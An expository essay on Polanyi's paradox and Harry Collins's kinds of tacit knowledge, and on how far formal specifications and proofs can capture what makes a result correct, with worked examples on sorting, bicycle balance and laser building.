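# Polanyi's paradox, kinds of tacit knowledge, and the limits of written correctness criteria

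## What is tacit knowledge, and what is a correctness criterion?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do or judge but have not put, or cannot put, into words. A cyclist has it, and so does a doctor who sees at a glance what is wrong with a patient. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has set down in words, symbols or formulas for others to use, such as a recipe or the rules of long division. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was the main promoter of the idea of tacit knowledge, and his slogan was "we can know more than we can tell". The economist David Autor later named this "Polanyi's paradox" in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014).

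The gap matters in formal verification, a branch of computer science that Polanyi did not write about. There, people prove mathematically that a program gives correct results, and such a proof needs a written statement of what "correct" means. If part of what makes a result right is tacit, that part is missing from the statement and the proof does not cover it. How serious this is depends on what "cannot tell" means and on exactly what a proof needs in writing.

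### Polanyi's claim

Polanyi was a scientist before he was a philosopher. Héder (2026), in *Knowing your robot*, recounts that he was born in Budapest in 1891, qualified as a doctor, became a leading physical chemist, fled the Nazis and was a professor in Manchester when the Second World War began. He thought philosophers had misdescribed scientific work. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) wrote that no rules account for how a scientist hits on a good idea for an inquiry, and that no firm rules settle whether a proposed solution is true. He developed this view at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and more briefly in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which grew out of lectures he gave at Yale in 1962.

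Polanyi's best-known example is recognising a face. We can pick out a person we know among a million others, but usually cannot say how we do it. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that any description we can give of a person fits millions of other people. The British police of his day kept a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and so on, from which a witness assembled a likeness, and even then the likeness was only one clue among others. He also described how the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised him only when they showed him a film of Gold walking.

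The other standard example is driving a car. In a passage that Autor quotes, Polanyi holds that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace a driver's skill. Elsewhere Polanyi imagines a learner who has memorised a driving manual without ever having seen a car. The learner has to match the illustrations to the real parts of the car and experiment at the wheel, and in time comes to drive by skill, with the text at the back of the mind.

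Polanyi explained these examples with a theory of attention. When we recognise a face, we attend to the face and rely on many details, such as the set of the eyes and the way the mouth moves, without attending to them. Polanyi called our awareness of the whole "focal" and our awareness of the details "subsidiary". We attend *from* the details *to* the whole they make up. His clearest illustration is a blind man's stick. Someone who uses a stick for the first time feels it jerk against the palm. With practice, the user stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip touching the kerb, while still relying entirely on the jerks as signs of what is at the far end.

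We could notice some clues if we chose to, but we cannot feel others, such as the contractions of the eye muscles that help us judge distance. Polanyi suggests an experiment that shows the effect of the noticeable kind. If you look at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger back and forth, it seems to swell as it comes nearer, which it ordinarily does not. The paper hides the surroundings that you normally see from the corner of your eye, and without them the finger no longer seems to stay the same size.

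When someone claims to know something but cannot tell it, it is hard to see what could support the claim. In *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, a lecture at Duke University, Polanyi (1964) addressed this problem with an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when these syllables appeared, but could not identify them when asked. The experimenter could therefore observe that the subjects knew something they could not tell. A rival psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 but accepted it in 1960.

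Most later uses of the term also rely on detecting tacit knowledge from people's performance rather than their testimony. In this experiment, however, the experimenters had the full list of shock syllables and could have read out what the subjects knew but could not tell.

### Three readings of "cannot tell"

Polanyi's phrase covers at least three different situations, and he moved between them without always marking the change.

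Sometimes people cannot tell what they know only because nobody has put it into words yet. Most swimmers keep some extra air in their lungs, which helps them float, but as Héder remarks, few notice that they do it. Once someone points it out, it is an ordinary fact about swimming. Polanyi accepted that motion studies, which break a skilled movement into its parts, can identify muscular acts that the performer could not name. He saw no conflict with his thesis, because before the study the performer already knew how to carry out those acts and could not say what they were. That is a fair point about the performer, but in making it Polanyi concedes that someone else may discover and write down what the performer cannot tell.

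Sexing day-old chicks, a common example in this literature, looks similar on inspection. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge*, reports that newly qualified sexers, after four to six weeks of training, could sort about 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy, and that with years of practice they reached 1,000 to 1,400 an hour at 98 per cent. The skill rested on a simple theory of genital differences, and learners often started from diagrams that they later stopped needing, though some philosophers have treated the skill as opaque even to those who have it.

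At other times "cannot tell" means that the person cannot tell while acting. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring himself to a halt, and a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. If you repeat the word "table" twenty times while attending to its sound and the movement of your tongue, it loses its meaning. Polanyi thought this was a matter of logic and not just of limited attention, because nobody can rely on a detail to perform or understand the whole while also examining that detail for itself.

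If he is right, this limit applies to the performer during the performance, but not to a coach with a camera or to the pianist the next morning. Polanyi said that taking a skill or a face apart can deepen our grasp of it, provided that we put it together again afterwards. But a clue looks different once we take it out of its setting, so a list of parts that people draw up afterwards may not match what they were relying on.

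The strongest reading, which Polanyi held, is that some knowledge can never be told by anyone. Part of his case concerns teaching. He argued that teaching people to ride bicycles or read X-rays does not amount to telling them what we know. Every definition of a thing in the world ends in pointing at examples, and the pupil has to work out by his own effort what the examples have in common, which the teacher could not say. Héder retells Polanyi's memory of a radiology class in which the professor could only describe in vague terms what to look for in a lung X-ray, but the students learned to see it anyway.

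In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* that Thornton discusses, Polanyi supposes that all human bodies are identical and that we have a map of the body in a thousand thin slices. Polanyi says that someone who knew only the slices would have data that fully determine where every organ lies, yet would not know the arrangement as a surgeon does. Thornton finds this hard to make sense of. The slices determine the arrangement only if they come with information about how they fit together, and then it is unclear why they are not a perfectly explicit statement of what the surgeon knows.

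Thornton also attacks the theory of attention on which Polanyi's account mostly depends. For recognition always to be tacit in Polanyi's sense, we would always have to recognise a thing by way of something else and never attend to that other thing. Neither condition seems to hold in every case. It is not obvious that we recognise a colour by any further clue, and Thornton thinks Polanyi's fallback, that we then rely on traces in the brain, is implausible. We can also attend to the clues we do use. Polanyi wrote that he could pick out his own raincoat among twenty without knowing how. But a man might recognise his coat by looking straight at the way sleeve and shoulder hang together, while lacking a tailor's words for it. He could still point and say "it's how it looks *here*". Thornton holds that tacit knowledge is practical knowledge of this kind, which people can convey by demonstration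 on the spot but not in words alone.

Thornton grants that people are often unaware of what their recognition depends on. The objections defeat only the argument that this must always be so. Several of Polanyi's most vivid examples also support something weaker than the strongest reading of his view. The best of these is the bicycle. Cyclists can't tell how they keep their balance, but Polanyi states the rule in one line. A cyclist corrects a lean of angle α at speed v by steering into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, so at twice the speed the curve must be four times as wide. His point is that the formula doesn't help anyone learn to ride. He makes the same point in the Duke lecture about spectacles that swap left and right. Wearers know from the start that they need only swap the sides back, but they still blunder about for days until they learn to see in a new way.

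So a written rule can describe a skill completely and still be useless for learning it. That uselessness mattered most to Polanyi, who was interested in how people come to know things, but someone who wants to check a result needs only the description. Differences of this sort later led the sociologist Harry Collins to divide tacit knowledge into three kinds.

### Correctness criteria, specifications and proofs

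A correctness criterion is what a result must satisfy to count as right, however anyone produced it. A procedure is a way to produce the result. For division with a remainder, the procedure is the long division that children learn at school. The criterion is much shorter: for whole numbers a and b, the quotient q and remainder r are right if a = b × q + r and r is at least 0 and smaller than b. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3 remainder 2, because 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and 2 is less than 5. A person who has forgotten long division can still use the criterion to check the answer.

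A formal specification is a correctness criterion written in a logic, a language with an exact grammar and exact rules for what follows from what. Most specifications of programs have the same general form:

for every input x that meets P, the output f(x) meets Q.

Here f is the program, P is the condition the input must meet (the "precondition"), and Q is the condition on the output (the "postcondition"), which may also involve the input. In the division example, x is the pair a and b, P is that a is not negative and b is greater than zero, and Q is the pair of conditions on q and r. If b is zero, the input does not meet P, so the program cannot break the specification, whatever it does.

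A proof is a chain of steps that ends in the statement to be shown, with each step following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A verifier is a program that checks the chain and accepts it only if every step is valid. Many verifiers also help to find the proof. A proof can cover every input, which testing often cannot. For example, a list of ten 32-bit numbers can take 2³²⁰ different values, roughly a 1 followed by 96 zeros, which is far too many to test.

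Sorting shows what can go wrong. Suppose a programmer wants a program that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and writes this as the condition Q:

each item in the output is less than or equal to the item after it.

A program can meet this condition, which seems to be what "sorted" means, without sorting its input. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no pair of items that could be out of order. The proof takes one line, and a verifier will rightly accept it. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 also passes.

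The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even this needs care. Suppose the added condition is that every number in the input appears somewhere in the output, and every number in the output appears somewhere in the input. Then a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes, though it has lost a 3. The condition that works is about counts:

every number occurs in the output exactly as many times as it occurs in the input.

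With both conditions, the empty list fails for every input except the empty one. For plain numbers, only one list meets both conditions for each input.

A proof is now worth having. Consider a program that starts with an empty output and takes the input items one at a time, putting each just before the first larger item already in the output, or at the end if there is none. At the start, the output is in order and contains exactly the items taken so far, namely none. Suppose both conditions hold at some stage and the next item is v. Everything to the left of v's place is no larger than v and everything to the right is larger, so the output stays in order. The output gains one v and is otherwise unchanged, so it still contains exactly the items taken. Both conditions therefore hold at every stage, including the last, when the program has taken the whole input, whatever its length.

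Even the repaired version is a partial specification, meaning that it covers only some of what makes a result right. It sets no time limit, so a program could satisfy it by trying every possible arrangement of the list until it finds one in order. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years. If the items are records, such as employees sorted by department, the specification also leaves open whether people in the same department should stay in their original order. Most users would want them to, but few would think to mention it.

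The requirement about the items went unsaid because people take it for granted. Someone who asks an assistant to sort a pile of exam papers assumes that the assistant will not throw the papers away, and the assistant assumes it too, so the instruction works without it. A verifier only compares the program with the formula, so it doesn't check anything the two people assumed but left unstated. This is the mildest form of "cannot tell", because nobody had needed to state the requirement, and once the empty list came up, the repair took a single line.

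It is harder to see how to repair the criterion for recognising a face than the one for sorting a list. The input x is now a photograph, which for a computer is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and the program should answer "yes" exactly when the photograph shows a particular woman, Anna. This criterion is easy to state in English, but in the logic Q has to be a condition on grids of numbers that holds for the pictures of Anna and no others. Her friends could not write that condition, even though they would judge nearly all of the pictures correctly.

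Whether a task's correctness criterion can be written down now matters for AI safety. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model, which describes the AI system's surroundings mathematically; a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects on those surroundings are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. Such a proof can cover only the harms that someone has managed to write into the specification.

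## What kinds of tacit knowledge are there, and which can be written down?

How much of the missing knowledge people can write into a specification depends on why it is still unwritten. Someone who knows a trade secret can write it down if they are willing to, but none of Anna's friends could describe her face adequately. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied scientists at work since the early 1970s, sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from telling it. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he described three kinds: relational, which people have left untold for no deep reason; somatic, which they hold in their bodies and brains; and collective, which belongs to a society. He thought people could in principle spell out the first two kinds, but he saw no way to spell out the collective kind.

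Collins expected the first draft of his book on tacit knowledge to take about four weeks, but the book took him two years. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* (2011), a reply to two reviewers, he attributes the delay to two things he was slow to see. First, he could not say what tacit knowledge was until he had worked out what explicit knowledge was, which as far as he could tell nobody had tried to do. Second, he had to separate relational knowledge from the other two kinds of tacit knowledge. This idea was so simple that he had overlooked it, and he had mixed up all three kinds in everything he had written before.

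### Strings

Collins's account of explicit knowledge starts from "strings", which are any physical things with patterns in them, such as ink on paper, sound waves in the air or the marks that waves leave on a beach. He avoided the word "symbol" because a symbol already means something, and he wanted to explain how a mere pattern can pass on knowledge.

One string can turn into another through ordinary cause and effect, which Collins calls string transformation. For example, a machine that reads a page aloud turns marks on paper into vibrations in the air without needing to understand them. On his view, knowledge comes in only when someone who shares the language interprets the string, so a book on a shelf contains strings but no knowledge. Explicit knowledge is then knowledge that strings can pass on, at least to some extent, in the right circumstances.

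The philosopher Charles Lowney, reviewing the book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), explains that the right circumstances can include a longer string. "Fold in the egg whites" is enough for a cook, but a beginner needs several sentences about how to move the spoon. The medium also matters, since a voice can convey tone that print cannot. Sometimes the receiver has to change before any string will work, for example by learning the language of the recipe.

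Collins distinguishes four ways of making knowledge explicit. People can supply a longer string ("elaboration"), or turn one string into another that someone can read, as when a codebreaker turns a cipher into English ("transformation"). They can also build a machine that does what the person does ("mechanisation"), or give a scientific account of the causes at work ("explanation"). Only some of these would help someone prove a program correct. Collins also lists eight grades of "cannot", from inconvenient to impossible.

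Mechanisation is the doubtful case. Collins's simplest machine is a sieve, which sorts stones better than a person can. Anyone who has the sieve can work out the criterion from it, which is that a stone should go through if it fits the holes. The criterion is rarely so easy to find. Collins also counts neural networks, programs that learn from examples, as mechanisms, and a network can do a job even when nobody has stated what counts as doing it right.

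Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects to defining "tacit" through its opposite in this way. Collins wrote in *New Scientist* that a robot with much faster reactions than ours might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, so that this part of cycling "is not quite so tacit after all". Thornton asks why a robot somewhere else should change what a cyclist knows when the cyclist rides exactly as before. He finds the same mistake in Collins's remarks on typing. A skilled typist knows tacitly where the keys are, a beginner who looks for each key knows it explicitly, and an automatic typing machine knows nothing, yet all three do the same task. Because Collins analyses the task, Thornton concludes that Collins's theory of tacit knowledge leaves out knowledge.

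This seems right about what cyclists and typists know, and Collins partly admits it. He wants to analyse knowledge as "stuff" that people pass around, but he also holds that only humans know anything, and he concedes that he has not fully reconciled the two views. Still, Collins's question is more useful than Thornton's to anyone who needs a written criterion. A verifier compares a program with a statement, and it does not matter whether the statement came from someone with the skill or from a physicist who has never tried it. Soler and Zwart (2013), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, offer a rule that would prevent most of the confusion. Anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should say for whom and when, and anyone who calls it explicit or explicable should say which of the four senses they mean.

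### Relational tacit knowledge

Some knowledge goes untold because people keep it secret. More often, the person who has it does not realise what the other person needs to know. Collins calls this "mismatched saliences", because different things stand out to the two people. The forgotten condition in the sorting example, that the output must contain the same items as the input, is an example.

*A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* (Henry, 2011), the other review to which Collins replied, applies the three kinds to medicine. Henry, a physician, gives the example of a doctor who is running late and fails to notice that his patient is annoyed. He and his colleagues had filmed routine visits and played the recordings back to the doctors and patients in interviews. Most of what the participants remarked on was relational in Collins's sense, meaning they had failed to notice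 it during the visit. Several patients recognised features of their own way of talking for the first time.

Collins thinks people can make relational knowledge explicit a bit at a time but could never finish, because there will always be more that nobody has noticed yet. So a condition missing from a specification is easy to write once somebody thinks of it, but nobody can tell from the specification alone whether another one is missing.

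Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, calls the relational kind an interloper in the scheme. If I know something and do not tell you, it is explicit knowledge for me, ignorance for you, and tacit knowledge for neither. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, finds the category more interesting than Collins does, because secrets show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit is. Collins had already given a partial answer in his reply to the reviewers. Until someone tells it, relational knowledge looks and feels like the other kinds to people who lack it, and they can get it only by spending time with people who have it. He had seen this among the scientists he studied in the 1970s, who could not build a new type of laser from published instructions alone.

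Soler and Zwart keep the category but want to rename it, because they think "relational" does not fit the principle that sets it apart. For example, the swimmers keep extra air in their lungs without noticing, so nobody is withholding the fact, and no relation between two people explains why it went unsaid. Soler and Zwart also point out that an individual's own intellectual tacit knowledge seems to have no place in Collins's scheme, and they suggest that knowledge can change from one kind to another over time. If so, a judgment about whether people can write something down may hold only for a particular time.

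### Somatic tacit knowledge

A cyclist stays upright through small corrections that the body makes too quickly for the rider to follow. Collins holds that this obstacle comes from the human body, not from cycling itself, and illustrates this by imagining someone cycling on the Moon. A bicycle falls over more slowly in weaker gravity, and a rider with enough time could read Polanyi's rule off a card, work out the curve and steer into it.

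Even on the Moon, a rider would not have time to do the arithmetic. If the rider's weight is about a metre above the ground, a small uncorrected lean doubles roughly every 0.2 seconds on Earth and every 0.5 seconds on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong. But Collins's claim is about what is possible in principle, so he can assume gravity as weak as he likes.

The written rule is also easier to adapt than the skill when gravity changes. For a balanced turn, the radius is about v²/(g × α), where v is the speed, g is the strength of gravity and α is the lean in radians. Polanyi could leave g out because it hardly varies on Earth. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 6 degrees, the radius is about 24 metres on Earth and about 150 on the Moon. Someone using the formula would only have to change g, while an experienced cyclist would have to learn to ride again.

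Collins treats typing in the same way. Skilled typists slow down if they attend to the rules by which they learned, but Collins attributes this to human limits rather than the nature of typing, since a machine could follow the rules at any speed. Henry gives a medical example about perception, in which a rash depends on slight changes in body temperature and in the level of certain antibodies in the blood. The patient cannot say when it began or how it has changed, because nobody can feel their antibodies. Doctors could build a device that measures both continuously, and might end up with an equation that predicts the rash.

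Collins concludes that science can in principle describe somatic knowledge, even if the people who have it could never use the description. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticizing artificial intelligence, thought that the human body makes people different in principle from computers. Collins disagrees, because he thinks another medium could hold whatever the body holds, though the strings might have to be so long that nobody could build the machine in practice.

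Much of what Anna's friends know about her face is probably somatic. Something in their eyes and brains separates pictures of Anna from pictures of other women, and a complete science of vision would identify it. Collins's claim that such knowledge can be written down "in principle" means that a criterion exists to be found, which doesn't help a programmer who needs one this year.

### Collective tacit knowledge

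Balancing is only part of cycling. In traffic, a rider also has to know whether a driver who has slowed down is giving way, how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and which official rules people really keep. These customs differ between cities, so a cyclist who moves from Amsterdam to Beijing can still balance but has to learn the new customs by riding among the people there. Collins, whose examples include driving in China, calls this collective tacit knowledge. It belongs to a society, and individuals get it by taking part in that society.

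Someone could write down the customs of Beijing traffic, but Collins replies that rules never contain all the rules for applying them, an idea he took from Wittgenstein. Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks a pupil to go on in the same way. Nearly everyone writes 10. The teacher could add the rule "add 2", but a pupil who continues with 82, 822 and 8222 has also added a 2 each time, in a sense. In a crowd at a school match, the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?" People know which answer the occasion calls for, and applying any further rule about occasions would take the same kind of knowledge. Meanings also shift as people use words, so no table that pairs strings with meanings stays correct for long.

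Thornton thinks that Collins draws the wrong lesson from Wittgenstein. Even if someone could doubt how to go on, it does not follow that anyone does, and an explanation can be complete without ruling out every strange reading. The problem disappears in a formal language because the formula 2n has one value for each n, and a computer will produce it every time. It returns when a person has to decide whether 2n was the right formula for the situation.

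Henry finds collective knowledge throughout medicine. A flow chart for diagnosing a rash assumes that the rash troubled the patient enough to see a doctor, and that threshold varies between cultures. One patient in his study was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her previous one. She could easily say so, but her judgement rested on a sense of what counts as kind in a doctor, and Henry doubts that anyone could derive a general formula for that sense.

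He also thought it probably impossible to build a machine that could reliably spot a rash that changed its shape, colour and place on the body. But programs trained on labelled photographs now recognise many skin conditions without being given a verbal description of a rash. Henry seems to have mistaken largely somatic knowledge for collective knowledge. An observer can't easily tell whether a judgement depends on belonging to a society or on good eyesight and long practice.

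Collins does offer some evidence that the two differ. People blind from birth can talk well about colour. He takes this to show that a person can pick up much of a society's knowledge through its language alone, without sharing all of its practices or having the usual body. He calls the ability to talk competently about a practice without performing it "interactional expertise".

He says nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that we will not get there in small steps from what we know now. He adds that some genius may come up with a scientific explanation of the social tomorrow. He compares the social with gravity as Newton left it, a force acting at a distance that had plain effects but that nobody could see or explain. In the book he called his claim about collective knowledge falsifiable. Language models, which learn from an enormous written record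 of what people say to each other, are the obvious place to look for a counterexample.

Taber was not convinced even in 2013. If people can detect the cues that tell them what a situation calls for, it seems that someone could in principle identify those cues, write them down and program a machine with them. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Stephen Turner argues that social interaction explains everything Collins wants to explain, without any need for knowledge held by a collective. Turner may well be right, but someone writing a criterion would still face judgements that vary with the setting and change over the years.

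Taber's objection matters more. Collins shows that we have no method for writing such knowledge down, and that rules need people to apply them. He does not show that the cues cannot be described, and his own qualification leaves open whether they can be.

### The baker and the boxer

Lowney's main complaint was that Collins had classed a master craftsman with a sieve and a copy-typist. A master adapts to situations nobody has met before. A fighter's body may respond to a new kind of blow in a way that is both inventive and right, and when a jazz musician improvises, it is hard to say whether the next chord comes from the body or the musical culture.

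Collins replied that he had never assigned whole activities to one kind. The three kinds usually occur together, which is one reason nobody had distinguished them before. A fighter's reflexes are somatic, but what counts as a right move is collective. Hitting an opponent over the head with a baseball bat would beat him, but everyone in the sport knows that it would not count. It would satisfy the words "defeat your opponent" but miss what people meant, just as the empty list did with "each item is less than or equal to the next". The condition missing from the fighter's instruction is much harder to write out in full.

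Collins's fullest example of the mixture involves a baker. In the 1980s engineers at Matsushita, a Japanese electronics company, were developing a home bread machine and could not get it to knead properly. A software developer on the team apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then put ribs inside the machine that had the same effect. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the story famous in 1995 as a case of a company turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge.

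To test this claim, Collins and Ribeiro made bread with and without such a machine (*The bread-making machine*, 2007). In an appendix to his book, Collins grants that a machine can take over much of what the baker does. The baker had never described the twisting movement, but once someone had seen it, an engineer could copy it. Collins argues that no machine can take over the judgement of how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

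A bakery can write down such tolerances, for example by requiring a loaf to weigh between 790 and 820 grams and rise to a certain height. But a written standard captures what is acceptable only for one product at one time. Large holes are a fault in a sandwich loaf and a merit in a ciabatta, and a crust that one generation calls burnt may be fashionable in the next. Collins's point still holds for deciding whether the standard fits and when it needs changing, which takes people who eat bread and know what others expect of it.

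In his review, Lowney objected that Collins separates the product from the process of making it. A master baker also judges the dough at every stage and repairs small faults. Lowney thinks practice in baking shapes how a baker judges the bread, so someone who had only eaten bread would judge it differently. He could be right about bakers, but this would be a small problem for Collins's account, because it would mean that some collective standards belong to a trade rather than to the public at large.

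### Other ways of dividing it

Nonaka and Takeuchi generalized from cases like the bread machine to a theory that companies create knowledge through four conversions. Apprentices pick up tacit knowledge from masters, people turn tacit knowledge into explicit concepts, they combine explicit documents into new ones, and they absorb explicit knowledge until it becomes tacit again. The theory treats all tacit knowledge as one kind that can be converted. Collins's division explains why turning tacit knowledge into explicit concepts worked for the twist but would not work for the standard of a good loaf.

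Other management writers complain that the term now covers too much, including things people know explicitly. They would keep it for cases where someone's behaviour clearly depends on knowledge they are unaware of. This would make Polanyi's shock experiment the model case again. It would exclude secrets, and also the patient's view that her doctor was kind, since she was well aware of it. Economists have argued separately about what it costs to write knowledge down and who would pay for it.

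An older division is the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction, made in the 1940s, between knowing how and knowing that. A person can know many truths about chess and still play it badly. Ryle argued that skill cannot consist in consulting rules before acting, because consulting a rule well also takes skill, and so would need another rule. His distinction does not settle what people can write down, since many skills, such as long division, have a complete written procedure. Collins starts from a similar point, saying that if philosophers took knowing something to mean knowing how to do something, they could stop worrying about whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge.

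### Too much to write, or impossible to write?

Collins argues that somatic knowledge is tacit because we are too slow to use the rules and the strings would be too long. In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) cites the bicycle example and rejects this explanation. Cheng argues that tacit knowledge is tacit because of its structure, and that no amount of time or recording equipment would let anyone write it down.

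Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic. The best cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the thickness of the blade, the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle fibres, the force of the hand, the particular ox and the wear on the knife. The best value of each depends on all the others. Cheng calls this continuous coupling, and claims that separate IF-THEN rules can never capture it.

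This is partly right, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose each of the seven factors has 100 settings. If the butcher could deal with them one at a time, he would need 700 rules. Because they interact, he needs a rule for each of the 100⁷, or 100 trillion, combinations. This helps to explain why people failed to write down expert skill as lists of rules. But in this example the structure matters because it makes the list too long, so the obstacle is still one of quantity.

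The stronger claim, that nobody could write the knowledge down in any form, fails for the bicycle example. Lean, speed and curve depend on one another continuously, but equations can describe such dependence, and the formula for the radius does so in one line. Cheng appeals to the study of movement through differential equations, which scientists write down and publish. He also says that language could in theory describe any skill in a thick enough manual, which is the view he set out to correct. He supports his wider argument with a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs, but this theorem also concerns the length of a description.

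In his main proof, Cheng argues that any human-readable set of rules that fully described a large language model would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s from the stated rules of specialists. Since expert systems are weaker than language models, he concludes that no such rules can exist. But the weakness of the expert systems people built does not prove that every possible set of rules would be weaker. A language model is itself a finite list of numbers with instructions for doing arithmetic on them, which a digital computer carries out in separate steps. So a complete written description exists, but it is far too long for people to take in.

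Cheng also remarks, correctly, that no geometric concept describes the exact shape of a watermelon. But a scanner can record the shape to the nearest millimetre as a list of numbers, which is precise enough for checking a watermelon because a criterion can have a tolerance. Nobody knows in advance whether a given skill has a short description, as balancing does, or only a very long one.

Collins would need a structural explanation for collective tacit knowledge, because the obstacle to writing it down is not length. Lowney warned that by ranking the kinds from easy to hard, Collins makes collective knowledge look like a more complicated version of the others. It differs because people would be describing something that depends on their own continuing agreement, which can change while they write. Someone writing a correctness criterion has to deal with each of the three obstacles differently.

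| Kind | What stops people from telling it | What writing a criterion would take |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | They are keeping it secret, have not noticed it, or do not realise that someone else needs it | Questions, observation and counterexamples. Each condition is easy to write once someone has found it, but nobody can be sure of having found them all |
| Somatic | The body and brain work too fast, or out of the person's sight | Measurement and a scientific theory, which may give a short formula, a very long one or none for the time being. A machine that copies the skill does not supply the criterion |
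| Collective | What counts as right depends on a society's judgement, which varies with the setting and changes | Nobody has a method for the whole. People can write a standard for one setting and period, and members of that society have to decide when it applies and when to revise it |

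## Is it the doing or the judging that cannot be put into words?

In many of the standard examples of tacit knowledge, people cannot describe the procedure they follow. Cyclists, for instance, cannot explain how they stay upright, though anyone can say what counts as falling off. A formal specification states the criterion for success, not the procedure. A verifier needs the text of the program it checks, but the program need not work the way a person does. So being unable to describe a skill does not prevent a proof that a program is correct, as long as someone can say what the skill is supposed to achieve.

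### Proving that a bicycle stays up

In a steady turn, gravity pulls a leaning rider down, while the turn tends to throw the rider outwards, back towards upright. The two balance when

tan θ = v² / (g × r),

which is Polanyi's rule in a form that also holds for larger leans. Here θ is the lean, v the speed, r the radius of the turn and g the strength of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At a lean of 10 degrees, tan θ is 0.176, so the radius is about 14 metres at 5 metres a second and about 58 metres at 10.

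The rule doesn't help a learner, and if read as an exact equation, it doesn't bring a bicycle upright either. It gives the curve that holds a lean steady, and a rider who wants to come upright has to turn more tightly than that.

The criterion is much easier to state. "Does not fall" could mean that the lean stays below 30 degrees at every moment. As with sorting, this criterion can be met by cheating, since a bicycle parked against a wall passes. Requiring the bicycle to reach the end of the street rules that out.

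A short proof shows that a machine can meet the part about leaning. If we treat the bicycle as a pole balanced on its wheels, then for small leans, measured in radians,

h × θ″ = g × θ − v²/r.

Here h is the height of the centre of mass, θ′ is how fast the lean is changing and θ″ is how fast θ′ is changing. Suppose a computer steers so that v²/r always equals 2gθ + dθ′, where d is any positive number. At 5 metres a second and a steady lean of 10 degrees, that means a curve of about 7 metres instead of 14. The equation becomes

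h × θ″ = −g × θ − d × θ′.

The quantity E = h(θ′)² + gθ² changes at the rate 2θ′(hθ″ + gθ) = −2d(θ′)². This is never positive, so E never grows. If the bicycle starts at a lean θ₀ and is not yet tipping, E starts at gθ₀², so θ² can never exceed θ₀² and the bicycle never leans further than it did at the start.

This proof does not describe what a cyclist does, but it does depend on a crude world model, which assumes that the bicycle can change its curve instantly. A real rider has to briefly steer the wrong way to begin a turn.

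In 2007 Meijaard, Papadopoulos, Ruina and Schwab published a better model, a set of equations for a bicycle made of four rigid parts, with 25 parameters such as the masses and the angle of the steering axis. Their example bicycle, with a rigid rider, steadies itself with nobody steering at speeds between about 4.3 and 6.0 metres a second, so a dummy strapped to the frame would stay up at 5 metres a second with no skill. A year later Kooijman, Schwab and Meijaard rolled a bicycle fitted with sensors along a level floor and found the equations fairly accurate at low speeds. The equations leave out skidding, so a proof that uses them does not cover riding on wet leaves. A criterion for riding considerately in traffic would also have to capture the customs that Collins calls collective.

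### A laser that works and a detector that might

Collins's first published study concerned a skill of this kind. He looked at how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In his 1971 master's dissertation, Collins recalls, he described the process as more like learning a new language than gathering separate pieces of information. He had never heard of Polanyi, but a referee of the later paper told him he was writing about tacit knowledge, so he changed the subtitle to "Tacit Knowledge and Scientific Networks".

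In the 1974 paper, Collins reported that only laboratories in touch with someone who had already built a working laser succeeded, and that contact with a go-between who had not built one was not enough. Some of the knowledge passed without either side noticing. One electrical lead had to be short, and people got this right by copying the layout of a working laser before they knew the length mattered.

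But the builders could easily tell whether they had succeeded. A working TEA laser scorches things placed in its beam. A visitor with no training could see this, and an engineer could write the test as a minimum reading on an energy meter.

Collins next studied a case without such a test. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, with sensors to pick up tiny vibrations. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing.

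To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors were good. A good detector registers waves if waves are arriving and nothing if they are not. But the physicists had built the detectors to find out whether waves strong enough to register were arriving. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. When he interviewed the physicists, they disagreed about whose experiments were good, and some of their reasons had little to do with equipment, such as the prestige of an experimenter's university or whether he had worked in industry.

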